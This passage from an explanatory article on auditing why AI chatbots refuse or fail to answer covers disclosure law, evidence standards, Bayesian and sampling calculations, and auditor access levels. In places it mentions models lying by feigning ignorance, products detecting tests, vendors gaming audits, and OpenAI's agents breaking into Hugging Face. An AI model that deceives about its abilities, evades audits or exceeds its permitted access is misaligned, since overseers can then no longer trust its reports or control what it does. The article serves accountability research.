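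A published restriction is better evidence of what a company intends than a published permission, because a company has little reason to publish a restriction it doesn't want but may gain from appearing more open than it is. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2026) describes the Model Spec as partly a target and doesn't claim that OpenAI's models already follow it perfectly. The public version may also omit details. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) announced a set of tests that OpenAI built to measure how far its models' behavior departs from the rules.

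OpenAI tells each model to follow the edition it was trained on, so an auditor investigating a refusal from 2025 shouldn't judge it by the August 2026 text.

### What the law requires

Most of this disclosure is voluntary, and companies differ widely in how open they are. Academic researchers score AI developers on what they disclose in the Foundation Model Transparency Index. In the December 2025 edition, 13 companies averaged 40 points out of 100, down from an average of 58 a year earlier. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image company Midjourney each scored 14. The index covers many subjects, such as training data and computing power, so a low score doesn't by itself show that a company hides refusals.

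Since August 2, 2026, the European Union's AI Act has required chatbot providers to ensure that people know they are dealing with an AI system, unless that is obvious. The duty doesn't cover naming the model that answered or explaining why it refused. Providers of general-purpose models must also document the models' capabilities and limitations for companies that build products on them, but the people who use those products aren't entitled to that information.

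Under the Act, the European Commission can demand documents from a model's provider and evaluate the model itself, with access to its source code if necessary. It could therefore obtain much of the evidence that a black-box auditor lacks.

Outside researchers may be able to get internal data through another EU law, the Digital Services Act, which lets approved researchers request it from very large online platforms and search engines to study risks to society, such as effects on elections. A service qualifies if it has at least 45 million monthly users in the EU and the Commission has designated it. OpenAI reported about 120 million for ChatGPT's search feature in 2025, but the duties begin only four months after the Commission notifies a company that its service has been designated. Researchers should therefore check the Commission's list first.

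The Act doesn't fit chatbots well. It requires platforms to give reasons when they remove or restrict something a user has posted, but a chatbot that refuses to answer hasn't removed anyone's post. If a designation covered only ChatGPT's search feature, researchers might also be unable to request data about refusals elsewhere in the product.

California's SB 53 has applied to developers of the most advanced models since January 1, 2026. Before releasing a new model, they must publish its intended uses and any general restrictions on its use. Large developers must also publish how they manage catastrophic risks, and the law forbids materially false or misleading statements about those risks. The law doesn't require developers to give notice when a restriction affects a particular answer. New York's RAISE Act, which has similar aims, takes effect on January 1, 2027.

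Since the start of 2026, California's law on companion chatbots, SB 243, has required operators to have a protocol for conversations about suicide and to publish its details online. The protocol must include referring users to crisis services. If a companion chatbot stops a conversation and gives a hotline number, an auditor can compare its response with the published protocol.

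## How much evidence each finding needs

An auditor can check a non-answer against a published protocol or a refusal code. In the eight cases from America.gov to Claude Fable 5, outsiders mostly had to start from puzzling output instead.

| Case | What outsiders saw | What that made unlikely | What settled the matter |
|---|---|---|---|
| America.gov | Answers, refusals and answers again on the 2020 election | Lack of knowledge | Nothing |
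| Google Photos | No results for "gorilla", though the app found other animals | A general failure of image search | Google confirmed a block |
| "David Mayer" in ChatGPT | Errors for one spelling but not for "David Meyer" | A model unable to write the name | Tests showed a filter, and OpenAI called the entry a mistake |
| Political subjects | Refusals that changed with the person or place in the request | Ignorance, in the best-matched comparisons | Tests showed that the subject mattered, but nothing settled the developers' reasons |
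| GPT-4 in 2023 | Lower scores in June than in March | Loss of programming ability | A retest that removed extra formatting from the code |
| Rerouting in ChatGPT and Codex | Another model's name in browser data and logs | Random changes in tone | OpenAI's announcements and statements |
| Claude in August 2025 | Worse answers and stray characters, differing between users | Very little | Anthropic's postmortem |
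| Claude Fable 5's hidden limits | No published measurement | Nothing | Anthropic's system card |

Outsiders did best when one word or spelling decided the result, because anyone could repeat the test and see the same contrast. Google and OpenAI then largely confirmed what testers had worked out. Outsiders did worst with overlapping faults and small losses of quality, where they would have learned little without the vendor. Testing alone did not establish the vendor's intent in any of the eight cases.

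### Evidence for three claims about the cause

To claim that a rule caused a non-answer, an auditor has to show that the product could have answered and that the suspected word or subject made the difference. At minimum, the auditor needs matched controls that the product answers while it refuses the originals. The auditor should repeat both in new sessions and on different days to make chance or a temporary fault an unlikely explanation. An answer from the same model without the product's instructions would strengthen the case. A specific record, such as the content-filter error that Rota received, can replace most of this testing. A misfire also meets this standard, because a rule causes it.

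The claim that a system cannot do something needs more evidence, since a failure is usually weaker evidence than a success. The auditor should try several methods and check that they work on another model known to have the ability. They should also confirm that the product fails at neutral tasks that need the same skill, with no sign of a block. The best evidence comes from supplying whatever seems to be missing. If a clinic's assistant answers a question about autism once it has a document on the subject, the missing document was very probably the cause. Without such evidence, the auditor can accurately report only that the product failed at everything they tried.

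A claim that a product mishandled a request asserts both that the request went to the wrong place and that nobody intended it to. A model field or a statistical test of which model answered can support the first part. The second is harder to support because deliberate rerouting leaves the same traces. The auditor should at least check that no published policy covers the switch and that the failures cluster by time, server or platform rather than by subject. Even then, the vendor usually has to confirm the fault or provide a log.

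### Evidence that the vendor intended it

A vendor can intend a rule without intending all its results, as OpenAI said happened with its block on "David Mayer". To show that a vendor intended a particular non-answer, an auditor needs evidence of the rule's purpose as well as its effect. Evidence of purpose could be a published policy describing that kind of request, a dated instruction to staff, or the messages in which staff agreed on the rule.

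Some vendor statements are much stronger evidence than others. A company has little reason to admit to a deliberate block that doesn't exist, so Google's confirmation that it had blocked "gorilla" was strong evidence. A claim of error is weaker because a company that acted deliberately might also make it to avoid blame. If 90 percent of companies that had made a mistake would say so, and half of those that had acted deliberately would say the same, the statement would favor a mistake by only 1.8 to one. Those percentages are invented, but the statement could settle the question only if very few companies that had acted deliberately would make it.

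Very selective refusals can be evidence of intent, but they don't prove it, since safety training could also produce selective refusals as a side effect.

### A worked example

In this example, a chatbot doesn't answer a question, and the auditor considers three causes. All the starting figures are invented. Deliberate abstention here includes misfires.

| | Deliberate abstention | Incapacity | Routing failure |
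|---|---|---|---|
| Probability before testing | 30% | 50% | 20% |
| Chance that a reworded question gets a correct answer | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Probability after that answer | 55% | 15% | 30% |
| Chance that the original question then fails in all 20 retries | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| Probability after both results | 74% | 20% | 6% |

The auditor uses Bayes' rule, multiplying the probability of each cause by the chance of the new result if that cause is true. After the reworded question, the products are 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18, 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 and 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10. Dividing each by their total, 0.33, gives about 55, 15 and 30 percent. The auditor then does the same with the second set of chances.

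The 20 retries are strong evidence against a routing failure, which would probably have cleared up during them. Abstention and incapacity each had a 0.7 chance of producing 20 failures, so abstention is still 3.6 times as likely as incapacity, as it was before the retries. To raise the probability of abstention to 95 percent, the auditor would need a result about seven times as likely under abstention as under the other causes. A good matched control might provide one.

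Multiplying the chances this way assumes that if the auditor already knew the cause, the first result wouldn't help predict the second. This assumption can easily fail. Suppose the routing failure is a wrong stored answer attached to the exact wording of the original question. The reworded question would get through, and the original would keep failing. The success of the reworded question then makes this kind of fault more likely, so the 0.1 for 20 failures is too low. If the right figure were 0.6, the final probabilities would be about 57, 16 and 27 percent, and a routing failure would still be a serious possibility.

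For the same reason, the 20 retries count as one result in the table. If they all came from one account within an hour, they may have shared a cache, a server or a risk flag. Counting them as 20 separate results would make the auditor far too confident.

The result also depends on the starting probabilities. An auditor who began with 10 percent for abstention, 80 for incapacity and 10 for a routing failure would finish with about 41, 54 and 5 percent after the same tests. Publishing the likelihoods along with the conclusion lets readers redo the calculation from their own starting probabilities.

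### How many requests to send

Matched controls work best when the auditor sends each sensitive question and its control close together, from the same account and in random order. The auditor then counts only the pairs in which exactly one question got an answer. If the sensitive feature made no difference, either question in these pairs would be equally likely to fail. The probability that the same type of question would fail in all six of six such pairs is then 2 × (1/2)⁶, or about 3 percent, which meets the usual 5 percent threshold, while five pairs would not be enough. If one pair has the opposite result, the auditor needs nine in total. The pairs should use different questions, because repeating one pair shows only that those two questions differ.

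If an auditor sends many requests and the suspected event never happens, its true rate may still be above zero but is probably below 3/n, where n is the number of requests. For example, a chatbot that answers 300 control questions without a refusal probably refuses fewer than 1 percent of such questions.

This rule comes from solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 for p, the rate at which n requests would have a 5 percent chance of producing no events. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* gives the exact solution, p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), for medical trials in which no patient has an adverse event. For n = 20, the exact limit is 13.9 percent and the rule gives 15 percent. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* warns that researchers who find no events must ask how thoroughly they looked. That warning applies strongly to silent degradation, because an auditor can't count weakened answers without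 a way to recognize them.

The same equation shows how many requests an auditor needs to trigger a rare rule at least once. Anthropic estimated, in the passage that Willison copied, that Fable 5's hidden limits would affect about 0.03 percent of traffic. For a 95 percent chance of meeting them, an auditor would need

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − 0.0003) ≈ 10,000

requests chosen at random from that traffic. On average, only three of the 10,000 would trigger the limits. An outsider also can't draw a random sample of other customers' requests.

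An auditor needs far fewer attempts with targeted prompts because they are much more likely to trigger the rule. If one in ten requests about training language models triggered it, 29 requests would give a 95 percent chance of seeing it at least once. If half did, five would be enough. But the auditor needs a good guess about the subject, and the results won't show how often ordinary users trigger the rule. If no prompt triggered it, that would limit the estimated rate only for similar prompts.

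### Testing a company's claim of a bug

Auditors can use large samples to test a vendor's explanation as well as to look for a rule. Le Merrer, Morgan and Trédan (2020) did this with Twitter in *Setting the Record Straighter on Shadow Banning*. Twitter denied shadow banning, which means making a user less visible without telling them, and in July 2018 it described some of the problems users had seen as bugs.

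In April 2020 the researchers checked more than 2.5 million profiles for three signs: the user never appeared in search suggestions, didn't appear in results even for their exact username, or had posts that other people saw as unavailable. They began with random accounts, bots, famous people and members of the French parliament. They then followed replies and retweets outward from each account to collect a neighborhood of people who interacted.

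In the neighborhoods around random accounts, 2.34 percent of users had restricted visibility, compared with 0.50 percent around the French politicians. The researchers then tested the hypothesis that a bug had restricted users, each with the same 2.34 percent probability. If so, the number of restricted users in each neighborhood should follow the binomial distribution, like the number of heads in repeated tosses of a biased coin.

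Many neighborhoods had far too many or far too few restricted users for a uniform bug to explain. In the most extreme one, the bug would have restricted about 16 of 703 users, but about 319 were restricted. The probability of that result under the uniform bug was about 10⁻³¹⁵. With hundreds of neighborhoods, some unusual results should appear by chance, but nothing close to this.

A model in which restrictions spread between users like an infection fit the data much better. Users who had interacted with a restricted account were restricted 9.3 percent of the time, about four times the overall rate.

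This is strong evidence against a bug that affects users independently and at random, but many real bugs don't work that way. Anthropic's routing fault in 2025 affected some users repeatedly, so the same test would probably have rejected a random bug there too, even though the fault was accidental. On Twitter, a faulty spam filter could have restricted whole groups of people who shared the same links. The study therefore rejects one simple version of Twitter's explanation, but it doesn't show that Twitter restricted anyone deliberately.

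Another result fits a deliberate policy somewhat better. All users whose posts were hidden were also missing from search results, and 97 percent of them were missing from suggestions. Only 9 percent of those missing from suggestions had hidden posts. Le Merrer and colleagues point out that penalties that grow with repeated offenses would produce this pattern. But they had only one snapshot, so they couldn't see whether anyone's penalties had increased.

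An auditor who is told that a bug was responsible can ask the company what kind of bug it was. A specific answer, such as "a server in one region failed" or "the spam filter misread a link", implies who should have had the problem, and the auditor can check that against the data.

### Whether inputs and outputs are enough

Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, argue that auditors need to see inside the system. They object that from outside, an auditor can't study an input or output filter separately from the model behind it, which is directly relevant to non-answers. They also argue that the results depend too much on which inputs the auditor happens to try, and that a developer who knows the tests can change the system's answers to them without fixing the underlying problem. They add that queries can show that a failure exists,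 but without further assumptions, no finite number of them can guarantee that there isn't one.

Casper and colleagues recommend two kinds of additional access. White-box access lets auditors examine the model's weights and internal calculations and train it further. Further training would help test a claim of incapacity, because it can bring out knowledge that a model doesn't normally show. "Outside-the-box" access covers documents, code, training data and the company's own test results. It would help more in judging intent, because documents can record why developers chose one design over another. To protect trade secrets, Casper and colleagues suggest letting auditors run tests through a controlled interface or at the company's offices, under confidentiality rules like those for financial auditors.

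*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends black-box access as the minimum an auditor should have, because it provides concrete evidence about the actual system, doesn't depend on how the system works inside, and allows tests that are easy to repeat. Auditors may still need more. The paper's claim that the results are guaranteed to match the system's behavior in practice is less convincing, since a product can treat accounts differently or detect when it is being tested.

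Research on how companies can cheat on audits supports giving auditors broader access. *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?* (2024) concludes that a company with a large enough model can always game a black-box audit without losing much accuracy. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (2026) examines how few answers a company would need to change to pass. Suppose an audit allows a gap of 10 percentage points between two groups' approval rates, and the real gap is 15. If the smaller group has 100 people, changing one person's decision moves that group's rate by one point, so about five changes would be enough. The paper proposes a protocol that prevents the company from tailoring its changes to the audit questions.

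In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) measured how much access helps with different tasks. They trained small neural networks to act as auditors and varied the networks' size, how many queries they received and how much of the audited model they could see.

More queries and a larger auditor network mattered more than access to the model's internals for estimating unfairness between two groups. This makes sense because the unfairness is a difference between average outputs, which can be measured from the outputs alone. Journalists who measure how often a chatbot refuses two kinds of question are doing a similar task, so a larger sample may help them more than access to the internals.

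Access mattered much more when the auditor had to detect a switched answer. In this test, a dishonest developer sometimes returned the model's response to a different input. The detection score was AUROC, the probability that the auditor rates a random dishonest response as more suspicious than a random honest one. With only the model's yes-or-no decisions, the score stayed at about 0.50, which is chance, however many queries the auditor had. Full access to the internals raised the score by about 0.19 on average. The audited models were very small, and the auditor had to judge each response separately. Someone comparing a chatbot's replies over several days has more evidence.

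The third test was the closest to feigned incapacity. The auditor had to decide whether replies from four open language models were lies. The average score was 0.90 with 3,000 transcripts and no access to the models' internal layers, and 0.92 with only 100 transcripts and access to one layer. But the auditor had learned from models instructed to deceive, and it did much worse on new kinds of lies, such as a model claiming not to know the answer when a user with harmful aims asked a question. Even with full access and the most data, the average score on new kinds of lies was 0.67. Internal access would therefore help an auditor test an "I don't know", but current detectors are far from reliable enough to show whether it is true.

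### Grades of assurance

Several proposals from 2026 would have auditors state how much confidence their access can support. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for audits of leading developers' safety and security claims:

| Level | Time and access | What the auditors could still miss |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months, with API access to several model versions and some private information | Gaps between documents and practice, and any deliberate concealment |
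| AAL-2, moderate | Months, with partial access to internals, decision records and staff interviews | Problems in areas they didn't sample, and sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Years, with full access to models and relevant internal messages | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous checks, with tamper-evident logs and unannounced inspections | Little that would matter |

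In January 2026, only AAL-1 was achievable. Brundage and colleagues expected AAL-2 to become possible by the middle of the year and AAL-4 perhaps in late 2027, if companies and funders invested soon.

The levels weren't designed for investigating refusals, but the distinctions between them apply well here. At AAL-1, auditors can turn safety classifiers on and off. Asking the same question both ways would show whether a classifier or the model was refusing. The outsiders who tested "David Mayer" needed a good deal of ingenuity to work that out. Interviews and decision records at AAL-2 would provide evidence of intent, as long as the company wasn't hiding anything. If an auditor suspects the company of lying about its intentions, only the higher levels offer much protection.

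In *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) propose three levels of access, from black-box access with minimal information to full access with comprehensive information. They point out that a model's written reasoning can help auditors distinguish a refusal or apparent underperformance from a real limit on its ability. Auditors could also test a "helpful-only" version, which has not been trained to refuse. If that version answers a question that the public version declines, incapacity is very unlikely to explain the refusal.

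Both papers count this kind of testing as black-box access, although ordinary customers can't turn off classifiers or use a helpful-only model. Two audits described as "black-box" may therefore have had very different chances of finding the cause, so readers need to know what each auditor could do.

*Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) includes a rating for inconclusive audits. "Inadequate access to perform the evaluation" is the lowest of its four ratings, and the whole system receives it if any one stage does. This rating would suit America.gov, where reporters couldn't see what had changed.

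Outside investigators can have limited access even after a serious incident. When OpenAI's agents broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face in 2026, the only external investigation was by three researchers who spent six days at OpenAI's offices. According to Goyal and colleagues, the researchers had to keep to seven agreed questions and couldn't query the main model involved, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report.

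### What logs and settings would add

A few internal records could settle many of these cases without access to a model's weights. Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026), in *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, describe how investigators could use logs, prompts, document stores and settings to reconstruct an incident. For a non-answer, the most useful records would be these:

| Question | Record that could answer it |
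|---|---|
| Which model or stored answer replied? | The server log, including the routing decision |
| Did a filter stop the answer? | The filter's log, with the rule and the text it flagged |
| What instructions did the model receive? | The full text sent to it, including the system prompt |
| Could it have found the information? | A copy of the document store from that day |
| Had anyone changed the rules? | Dated versions of the prompt, filter and routing settings |
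| Who wanted the change, and why? | The change request and staff messages |

Some of this evidence disappears quickly. The full text that reaches a model is usually lost after the request unless the company has logged it, and document stores keep changing, so an auditor should promptly ask the vendor to preserve the logs. Training data and weights last longer, but outsiders are least likely to get them.

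The vendor may also update or retire the model before anyone investigates. Dehghantanha and Homayoun propose "model version attestation", a verifiable, timestamped record that links an answer to the exact model, settings and documents that produced it. If a question was refused on Tuesday and answered on Wednesday, an auditor could use such records to tell whether the same system responded both times. The EU's AI Act requires automatic logs for high-risk systems but doesn't define this kind of attestation.

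Dehghantanha and Homayoun show how access affects confidence with an invented incident in which a financial assistant starts recommending a fraudulent product. The model's developer can trace the behavior to corrupted training examples with high confidence. The firm that uses the assistant can use its logs and documents to rule out some other causes with medium confidence. A regulator with only the outputs can show that the assistant behaves badly but can't tell whether the cause is in the model or in what it was given to read.

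Logs are less helpful when a model has learned during training to refuse. The log would show that the right model received the question, that no filter intervened and that the model declined, but there may be no written rule requiring the refusal. To learn whether the developer wanted that refusal, an auditor would need the training examples, the instructions to the people who rated the model's answers, or the developer's tests of when the model refuses.
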